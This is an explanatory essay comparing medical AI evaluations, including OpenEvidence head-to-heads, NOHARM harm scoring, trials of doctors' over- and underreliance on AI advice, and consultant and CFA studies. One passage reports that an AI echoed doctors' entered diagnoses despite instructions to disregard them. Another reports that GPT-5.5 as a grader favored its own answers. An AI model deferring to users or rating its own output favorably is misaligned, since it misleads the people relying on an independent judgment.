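These numbers compare one system with another, but they are easy to mistake for error rates. When doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they called OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time. They rated the two about equal in the other 40.3%. A system could win every comparison and still answer one question in ten wrong, as long as its rivals were worse. Feng's results can therefore help a doctor choose a tool, but they don't show how closely to check its answers.

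The doctors also weren't verifying the answers in any depth. They spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, including reading both answers and making five judgments. When two doctors rated the same pair, their ratings were within one step on a five-step scale about three-quarters of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Longer answers tended to get better ratings for accuracy, which hurt GPT-5.5, whose answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence had a positive win difference even when its answer was shorter.

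OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the doctors who graded the answers. Of the 12,000 doctors it contacted, 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, and the statistician who ran the analysis didn't know which system was which. The team published the questions, answers and ratings, so critics can check much more of this study than of the NYU questions.

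About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognized its style. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may have widened the lead, but the lead didn't depend on having an account. Bias in the choice of questions is harder to correct for. Doctors may bring OpenEvidence the questions it handles well and take the rest elsewhere, which would tilt the sample in its favor.

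### Why the tests disagree

The table's fourth test, the NOHARM benchmark, measures patient harm more directly. It comes from the same project as the trial that let doctors choose their own tools.

| Test | Questions | Graders | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanath and colleagues, 2025 | MedQA and HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | General models |
| *Nature Medicine* version, June 2026 | The same, plus 100 from NYU doctors | Three AI models; 12 doctors for the NYU questions | General models |
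| Feng and colleagues, June 2026 | 620 from OpenEvidence users, plus 187 from HealthBench | 149 doctors matched by specialty | OpenEvidence |
| NOHARM, July 2026 | 100 consultations, each with ten variations | AI, using doctors' ratings of possible actions | Clinical tools |

The most obvious explanation is the source of the questions. The NYU questions came from doctors using a version of GPT, and those in Feng's study came from doctors using OpenEvidence, so each product did well on questions from its own users. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and Feng's were far longer. But length may not be the important difference, since the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are each a sentence or less.

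But both teams used HealthBench, so the source can't be the whole explanation. OpenEvidence did far worse on it than the general models in the NYU tests but came first in Feng's. That difference must come from something else, such as the grading, the product versions or the particular HealthBench questions each team drew.

Using AI graders instead of doctors doesn't seem to be enough to reverse the result. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs as the doctors, the models generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best. Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, argues that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance," and the study found some support for this. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, particularly on accuracy.

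The scoring method could matter more. An answer scores well on a fixed list of criteria by covering what the list's designers expected, while a specialist comparing two answers can prefer the one with better sources. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the NYU study, suspects that the doctors in the study favored the general models partly because those models write more fluently.

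OpenEvidence also changed. The NYU team collected OpenEvidence's exam answers in September 2025, and Feng's team used the version available in June 2026. The general models changed too, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's case. No study has tested the old and new versions of OpenEvidence on the same questions with the same graders, so it is unknown how much of the reversal comes from a better product. All four tests predate the models that OpenEvidence launched in September 2026.

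The last difference is the prompt. Feng's team gave the general models web search but little instruction beyond the question. This fairly tests what a busy doctor gets from typing in a question, but probably understates what the same models can do with better instructions.

Some doctors use both kinds of tool. Adam Rodman, a senior author on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for second opinions on tricky cases. Choosing by task makes more sense than looking for an overall winner, though the later NOHARM results might make him reconsider using a general model for the tricky cases.

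### How NOHARM counts harm

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors independently rated every action on a nine-point scale. The doctors judged whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and how badly a patient could suffer if someone took an inappropriate action or left out an appropriate one.

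In one published example, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose and sending her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with the dose, using premedication and a slower infusion. Gemini's advice was an error of commission, meaning that it recommended something harmful. An error of omission would be failing to mention a test or referral that the patient needs.

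The July 2026 version combines both kinds of error in one score. Precision, P, is the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall, R, is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommends. Both are weighted by severity, with mild, moderate and severe harms counting 1, 8 and 24. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a patient needs four actions. Omitting the first would cause severe harm, omitting the second or third would cause moderate harm, and omitting the fourth would cause mild harm. Their weights add up to 41. A model that recommends all but the fourth has a recall of 40/41, or 98%. A model that recommends all but the first has a recall of 17/41, or 41%. If neither model recommends anything inappropriate, their F1 scores are 99% and 59%. An unweighted count would score them equally, since each recommended three of the four actions.

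A separate measure is the share of cases in which a model makes at least one severe error. According to Palmer, this was 2.9% to 5.4% for four clinical tools (OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, AMBOSS and Glass Health) and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so a doctor who rejected every model because of these errors might not be protecting patients. Wu and colleagues warn that the rates apply to their selected cases and scoring rules and don't measure how often patients come to harm.

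In the first version of NOHARM, published in December 2025, 76.6% of severe errors were omissions. Lazarus mistakenly attributes this figure to the July test and applies it to all harmful errors, about half of which were omissions in the first version. The cases themselves explain part of the pattern, since 64% of the severe errors from randomly picked recommendations were also omissions.

Omissions are hard for a doctor to catch, because opening every citation can expose a false statement but won't reveal a test the answer left out. In the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, d, the share of errors a check catches, is therefore likely to be lower for omissions. A doctor can compensate by writing down a plan before reading the AI's answer, but that takes longer than checking links.

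Nadler said OpenEvidence's users start with questions they know the answer to and branch out once they trust it. Testing it this way helps them catch false statements but is less useful for omissions in unfamiliar fields, where the doctor doesn't know what a complete answer should contain.

### Prompts, retests and leaked answers

In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues tested models with no special instructions and with prompts that asked for a complete plan in either 200 or 500 words. General models needed such a prompt to do their best, while the clinical tools did not. The clinical tools' performance also held up better when the researchers varied how they presented a case. A doctor who types quick, unpolished questions therefore has more to gain from a clinical tool than one who writes careful prompts.

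OpenEvidence also objected to this study, despite doing well in it. Nadler told Lazarus that a rigorous method "does not allow AIs with perfect memories to ask for 're-tests,'" and pointed out that no journal had peer-reviewed NOHARM. No journal had peer-reviewed Feng's study either, in which OpenEvidence came first. Wu and colleagues report that one unnamed company asked them to repeat a manual test because its system was in the middle of an update. They show both results, and the main scores for the clinical tools came from separate automated testing.

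The researchers also looked for signs of memorization. They had made 30% of the cases public and kept the rest private. To see how leaked answers would affect scores, they gave one model the public answers and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and noticeably worse on the private ones. None of the real products showed this gap. Comparing public and private scores gives stronger protection against leaked answers than either MedQA or OpenEvidence's 2025 announcement offers.

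Companies could still decide whether to take part. For the first version, the researchers approached seven makers of clinical tools, but only AMBOSS and Glass Health had automated access available and agreed to participate. OpenEvidence and Doximity joined in July, but UpToDate's tool is still missing. The lead of "clinical tools" therefore applies only to four products whose makers let researchers test them.

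### What an exam score predicts about safety

In the December 2025 version of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models and compared the results with the models' published scores on other benchmarks. They measured safety, completeness, and restraint separately. Safety was how well a model avoided harm, weighted by severity. Completeness was the share of cases in which it recommended every highly appropriate action. Restraint was the share of its recommendations that were clearly appropriate, not merely debatable.

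The correlation, r, shows how well a straight line predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its score on the other, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the two scores have in common. The last column, calculated from r, is the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is also better on the NOHARM measure, if scores follow bell curves.

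| Benchmark | NOHARM measure | r | Shared variation | Higher scorer also better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Restraint | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Safety | 0.61 | 37% | 71% |
| LMArena (users' votes between two answers) | Safety | 0.64 | 41% | 72% |

These were the only statistically significant correlations. No benchmark correlated significantly with completeness. The medical exam benchmark didn't correlate significantly with safety, although a science test and a popularity ranking did.

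A doctor who knows only that model A beats model B on MedQA can guess that A makes fewer debatable recommendations. That guess will be right about two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. The exam score gives the doctor no good basis for guessing which model is less likely to leave out something important.

This makes sense given how the exam works. A multiple-choice question lists the options, so a model never has to come up with an action itself. It also gives credit for the single best choice, while a patient may need five things at once. Across 176 models and combinations of models, those with more restraint tended to be less complete (correlation −0.69). OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest restraint of any single model, but it recommended every highly appropriate action in only 28% of cases.

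The correlations are uncertain. Even if all 31 models had published MedQA scores, the plausible range for an r of 0.51 would be about 0.2 to 0.7. Finding no link with completeness doesn't prove there is none. The sample also included weak models such as GPT-4o mini, which make a trend easier to see. Among today's leading models, whose exam scores are nearly identical, MedQA probably predicts even less. GPQA-Diamond would have the same problem once every leading model did well on it.

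The low correlation with exams means that the exam score is a poor way to find the best model, but it doesn't mean that the models are worse than doctors. On 30 of the cases, the best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety than ten internal medicine doctors who worked without AI.

### The new number ones

After the December version of NOHARM came out, AMBOSS, a medical education and reference company, published *Ranked #1 in Stanford–Harvard NOHARM Study for clinical care safety*. Its tool scored 62.3% overall, compared with 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*. But the tool's rate of severe errors was statistically indistinguishable from the rates of four general models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper one.

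The July version gave several companies results to advertise. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI*, doesn't mention AMBOSS. Lazarus reported that Doximity's tool "came out on top." Two weeks after Doximity's post, AMBOSS announced in the headline of its *Independent benchmark* (2026) that it "ranks #1 again," with an F1 score of 86.15% and severe errors in 2.9% of cases. OpenEvidence instead advertised that doctors freely choose its product.

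Palmer reports that none of the differences among the four clinical tools was statistically significant. NOHARM's 1,100 items are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and a tool that fails one version of a case is likely to fail the others. Because results were so similar across versions of the same case, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 120 to 180 independent cases. The lowest and highest severe-error rates were 2.9% and 5.4%, a difference of about four cases in 150.

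Mullie wrote that "meaningful differences between clinical AI systems are becoming increasingly visible." That is true of the gap between the four clinical tools and the general models, but a different set of 100 patients could easily have changed which of the four ranked first.

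## Trials of doctors working with AI advice

A doctor who picks one of the top-ranked tools still has to decide, case by case, which of its suggestions to use. NOHARM ranks tools by the answers they give, before anyone acts on those answers. In randomized trials of AI advice, doctors have both ignored good advice and followed bad advice.

### A strong model that barely helped

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial in which 50 US doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual references, such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing whether the doctor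 had used GPT-4.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It couldn't have memorized the answers, because the cases had never been released publicly.

The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The adjusted difference between the two groups was 2 points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 8 points better. But if doctors had simply adopted GPT-4's answers, they would have gained far more than 8 points.

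Prompting may explain some of the gap. The researchers refined a prompt over several rounds and entered it with the full case, while the doctors asked whatever they liked. More than half of the doctors had never used the chatbot or had used it less than once a month. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write prompts or building good ones into hospital software.

The scoring may also have favored the model, because most of the points were for filling in a form thoroughly, which takes a language model seconds and a doctor several minutes. A score of 76% therefore doesn't mean that doctors got a quarter of the diagnoses wrong. Doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a correct final diagnosis, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.8, so the trial is weak evidence about final diagnoses.

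A third possibility is that doctors saw GPT-4's correct answers and kept their own. Average scores can't show how often that happened.

### What later trials found

Later trials were more encouraging. NEJM Clinician summarizes one in which 92 doctors made testing and treatment decisions in five complex cases. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, calls the improvement in a similar trial of patient care tasks modest. It suggests that doctors may benefit more if they are trained in AI or use software designed for collaboration.

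Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested that kind of software on the same six cases Goh's team had used. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and point out where the two disagreed. Of the 70 doctors who took part, some saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the others saw it afterward.

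| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Everett and colleagues credit the software's design for the improvement over Goh's earlier trial, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. That is plausible, but the doctors in Everett's trial also used generative AI more often. About 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial.

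The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of their 7-point gain could have come from taking a second look. Asking another group to revise their answers without AI would have measured that effect. A second look can't explain the AI-first group's 10-point lead, because those doctors answered only once.

### Good suggestions left out

The physician study in NOHARM used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, and harder questions. Across 606 management plans from 101 US doctors, Wu and colleagues found that doctors scored significantly higher when they were allowed to use AI.

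But the improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided doctors and leading models working alone. Some doctors never used the GPT-5.4 chat, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. The number of messages had almost no relationship to the score.

The chat transcripts point to a different problem, underreliance. GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions that the doctor then left out of the plan. This is easy to miss because a doctor who ignores half of an AI's answer still counts as an AI user. Doctors also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 hadn't mentioned. The paper charts both kinds of disagreement across 222 chats but gives no rates in its text.

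In a simulation, adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the doctors' own plans scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or GPT-5.4 alone. The doctors and the model evidently made different mistakes. Adding every recommendation isn't a sensible rule for real patients, though, because the experts who rated the actions considered medical harm but not cost.

The study may overstate how much the doctors overlooked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it. For example, a doctor may not bother to write down that a patient should come back if symptoms get worse. The researchers gave the doctors and the models nearly identical instructions to be complete, but doctors may still not have seen such advice as part of their job.

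A perspective essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 draws a more radical conclusion from results like these. According to Medical Economics, it argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI working together. The actual scores in NOHARM fit that pattern, but the simulation suggests that it isn't inevitable. The cases are also written ones, so someone has already talked to the patient, examined them and chosen what to write down.

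### Errors planted in half the cases

In the trials described so far, following the AI more closely would usually have helped. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

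All the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual resources. One group got the recommendations unchanged. For the other, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Measure | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three cases | Adjusted difference |
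|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors hurt accuracy only in the cases that contained them, accuracy fell by about 28 points in those cases (14 divided by one half). If the errors also had no effect on the 30% of doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, accuracy among the other doctors fell by about 40 points on those cases. Scores varied more in the group with flawed advice, which would be expected if some doctors caught the errors and others didn't.

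However, a doctor who spotted a mistake in one case might have stopped trusting the AI and rejected its good advice in the next. Some of the 14 points could then reflect underreliance, even though the researchers designed the trial to measure overreliance.

The training didn't make the doctors immune to automation bias, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had received it. The doctors also knew they were in a study and had more than 12 minutes per case. The trial's registry entry lists fatigue during long shifts among the likely causes of automation bias, so the effect could be larger in a busy hospital.

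### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

One objection to the trial is that wrong information from any source might lower accuracy just as much. A doctor who is given another patient's lab results will probably make a worse diagnosis too, but that isn't automation bias. The trial can't rule this out because it compared wrong AI advice only with correct AI advice.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to give some doctors the same wrong advice but tell them it came from a colleague. If accuracy fell equally in both groups, the problem would be wrong advice in general. If it fell further with the AI label, doctors would be trusting the advice more because they thought it came from AI. The trial would also need a group with no advice, to separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. Doctors should be free to ignore the advice, as they were in Pakistan, because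 the label could affect whether they look at it.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues ran part of this experiment in *Do as AI say* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. They showed 265 doctors eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

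Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were no less affected by it. Individual doctors also differed a lot. Among internal and emergency medicine doctors, 42% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, while 17% rejected the wrong advice both times. For radiologists, both figures were 28%.

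A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did find that doctors were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. This suggests that an AI label can make doctors more willing to accept help, but the study used only correct advice, so it couldn't test whether the label also makes them more likely to accept mistakes.

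Other experiments do include a group without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below the level they reached without advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports another experiment, in which a systematically biased AI model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, also below their baseline. Explanations of the model's predictions raised accuracy to 63.9%, which wasn't a significant improvement.

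This evidence mostly supports the objection. It shows that bad AI advice is worse than no advice, but not that it is worse than equally bad advice from a person. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the risk, since the patient is no better off if a colleague's mistake would have been just as convincing. If any plausible suggestion can mislead doctors, warning them about AI in particular may do little except make them reject its good advice.

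The advice in these studies was also labeled only "AI." Doctors might treat it differently if the label were "an AI with a perfect score on the medical licensing exam." Adding a group that saw this label would directly test whether a headline score makes people more likely to follow incorrect advice.

### Four outcomes behind one score

The AI's advice is either right or wrong, and the doctor either follows it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows three imaginary doctors who each see 100 cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them. For simplicity, we assume that a doctor who rejects right advice always gets the case wrong, and one who rejects wrong advice always gets it right.

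| Outcome | Trusting doctor | Skeptical doctor | Inconsistent doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor follows | 78 | 62 | 70 |
| AI right, doctor rejects (underreliance) | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| AI wrong, doctor follows (overreliance) | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| AI wrong, doctor rejects | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| **Correct diagnoses** | **80** | **80** | **80** |

All three score 80%, the same as the AI alone. If they also scored 80% without AI, a trial would show no effect of the AI on their scores. But the trusting doctor accepts 18 of the AI's 20 mistakes, the skeptical doctor rejects 18 good suggestions, and the inconsistent doctor does some of each. A warning to be more careful with AI would help the trusting doctor and probably hurt the skeptical one.

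The doctors' scores would diverge if the AI's accuracy changed but their habits didn't. If the AI were right in 95 cases, the trusting doctor would get about 93 right and the skeptical doctor 78. If it were right in only 50, the trusting doctor would get about 54 right and the skeptical doctor 84. As models improve, skepticism leads doctors to reject more correct advice. But a doctor who follows nearly all of an AI's advice because of an impressive exam score is relying on it to be as accurate on the cases at hand as it was on the exam.

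*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Weighting these rates by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions gives the following averages.

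| Outcome | Inexperienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right, rating right | 22.3 | 23.0 |
| Suggestion right, rating wrong | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Suggestion wrong, rating wrong | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Suggestion wrong, rating right | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| **Correct ratings out of 40** | **24.7 (62%)** | **28.5 (71%)** |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have got 28 of the 40 cases right, or 70%. The inexperienced group did worse because they departed from about six good suggestions and also got nearly ten cases wrong when the suggestion was bad. In some of those ten cases, they may have rejected the suggested rating and chosen a different wrong one.

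Experience helped almost only when the suggestion was wrong. The two groups did nearly equally well with correct suggestions, so a test that included only good advice would have made them look equally safe. Like a headline score, the ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before its errors began. But the study had no comparison group that skipped those ten, so nobody can tell how much difference they made.

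### Who should go first?

Having doctors write down their own opinion before they see the AI's might reduce overreliance, but the evidence conflicts. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher overall than those who saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

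A dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published version August 2026), points the other way. It tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. But the doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, particularly when the answer came with a written explanation.

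Seeing the AI's answer first may make doctors more like the trusting doctor in the table, which would explain both results. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored well above unaided doctors, so deferring to it usually helped. With a less accurate AI, the same deference would lower scores. Whether doctors should see the AI's answer first therefore depends on how reliable the AI is on that kind of case, which an exam score doesn't measure.

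In Everett's trial, when doctors saw the AI's opinion after making their own assessment, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. An average would show only the net gain, but a hospital would also want to know what happened in the 12 cases where scores fell.

The doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's possible diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had entered them first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened despite instructions to the AI to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore enter the case without mentioning a diagnosis, because the AI may otherwise do little more than repeat it.

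### Can doctors learn from the results?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that doctors can have difficulty learning to recognize bad advice even when they see how their patients do. In the first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered.

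The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors still generally trusted the AI's labels and struggled to learn from the results that contradicted them. In a second experiment, the drug didn't work for anyone, and they failed to notice that too.

The doctors' own decisions could have made the labels look accurate. Suppose a doctor treats 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others. On average, 18 patients in the first group recover, compared with 13.5 in the second. The first group did better only because more of them got the drug, but the difference makes the AI seem right. To discover the mistake, the doctor would have to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

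The task was artificial because the doctors knew nothing about the patients except the AI's label. In a hospital, they would have other information that could expose a bad classification. But they would rarely see 60 similar patients in a row or learn each result immediately, so they could easily learn less from experience.

Another approach is to warn doctors about specific answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. Each rating was an average of scores from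 three other types of language model.

Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but the traffic light probably had the larger effect. A benchmark score is the same for all six cases, so it can make a doctor more trusting or more skeptical overall without showing which three answers are wrong.

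## Consultants and financial analysts

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, did realistic client work. They made up about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consulting staff. The experiment used a task that GPT-4 got wrong on its own, whereas researchers in the Pakistan trial planted errors in ChatGPT's advice.

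Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the consultants to keep working without AI, a third to use GPT-4, and a third to use GPT-4 with a short overview of how to prompt it, given in videos and documents. The consultants had a reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted toward their annual bonus.

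### Eighteen shoe tasks and one brand

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple prompts.

The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews.

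| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand task: clarity and persuasiveness (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 raised the quality of the shoe work by about 32%, and the consultants with the lowest baseline scores gained the most. Graders with experience in footwear design found even larger gains than the original graders, so fluent business prose probably doesn't explain the result.

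On the brand task, 16% of recommendations were wrong without AI and 35% were wrong with it. The paper's abstract says that consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to be correct, but their accuracy was 19 percentage points lower, or about 23% lower in relative terms.

The wrong recommendations were also well written. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 without AI and about 7 with it, while correct ones written without AI averaged 6.0. A partner who reads the memo but doesn't reopen the spreadsheet could easily prefer the wrong advice. That partner's detection rate, d, would be very low in the earlier formula for when a check is worth doing.

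Learning how to prompt a model well doesn't necessarily teach people when to doubt its answers. Consultants who received the overview did worse on the brand task than those who only had GPT-4. If the overview made no difference, a gap that large would occur about one time in 12, so this is weak evidence that brief training did harm. The trained group also finished about five minutes sooner, which would fit with trusting GPT-4 more.

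The 19-point loss comes from a single task that the researchers designed to be hard for GPT-4, so it doesn't measure how often AI harms consulting work.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI does well a "jagged technological frontier." AI helps with some tasks and worsens the results on others that consultants find equally hard, so judging AI by what people find difficult is misleading. The frontier can also run through a single assignment. The brand task required an analysis that GPT-4 got wrong and a persuasive memo that it wrote well.

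Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an AI's exceptional performance on neighboring tasks can lead people into error. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because no consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand task. Researchers could test it by letting some consultants see GPT-4 succeed on the shoe tasks before giving them the brand task, and by telling some about its bar exam score. The consultants may well have known about that score, which was then three months old, but the study didn't measure its influence.

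The experiment used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, which is very old. A current model might solve the brand task easily, and the researchers point out that any task can move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps. He adds that the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations," which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a busy consultant to notice.

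### Passing the CFA exams

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams are a well-known three-level qualification for investment professionals. ChatGPT failed the first two levels in a 2023 study, *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 980 questions from mock exams, and all six of the newer reasoning models passed every level.

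Gemini 3.0 Pro got 97.6% on Level I, and GPT-5 got 94.3% on Level II. (The paper's abstract mistakenly lists the 97.6% under Level II.) Level III includes written answers about longer cases, and Gemini got 92.0% there, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5. An analyst who chose GPT-5 for its lead on Level II would have picked the weaker model for written work. Another AI model graded the written answers, though, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favored longer ones.

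A "pass" here is an estimate because the CFA Institute keeps its pass marks secret, though the exact mark matters little for a model that scores 95%. *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023) set the marks at 70% overall on Level I, 60% on Level II and 63% on Level III, with a minimum for each topic on the first two levels.

Ethics was the weakest subject for the best models, which got about 17% to 21% of the Level II ethics questions wrong. The two mock exams together had only about 24 ethics questions, so this amounts to four or five mistakes.

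Patel and colleagues conclude that reasoning models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts. The scores support this for the knowledge the exams cover. But a CFA question supplies the relevant facts, which an analyst usually has to find, and the multiple-choice sections also supply three possible answers.

### The same model with company filings

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) tests models on one part of a financial analyst's job, answering questions from public documents. These are mainly the reports that US companies file with regulators. Experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms helped design the 537 questions. The model can search the web and the official filings database, and it has tools for saving and rereading documents.

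The easiest questions require one figure, such as a company's revenue in a particular quarter. The harder ones include financial modeling. One example is to calculate how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash and short-term investments and could borrow up to twice a standard measure of its annual earnings. The arithmetic is simple, but the AI model has to find the right numbers and select which ones to include. This is still a smaller task than building a full spreadsheet model that a colleague could take over.

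An AI grader marks an answer correct only if it contains every key point in the expert's answer and does not contradict it.

Both studies tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It passed all three levels of the mock CFA exams, scoring about 91% on Level I, but answered only 25% of the filings questions correctly. Its exam scores were therefore a poor guide to whether an analyst could delegate this kind of research to it. The gap doesn't prove that GPT-4o had less financial knowledge than those scores implied, because the filings test was stricter and required the model to use search tools.

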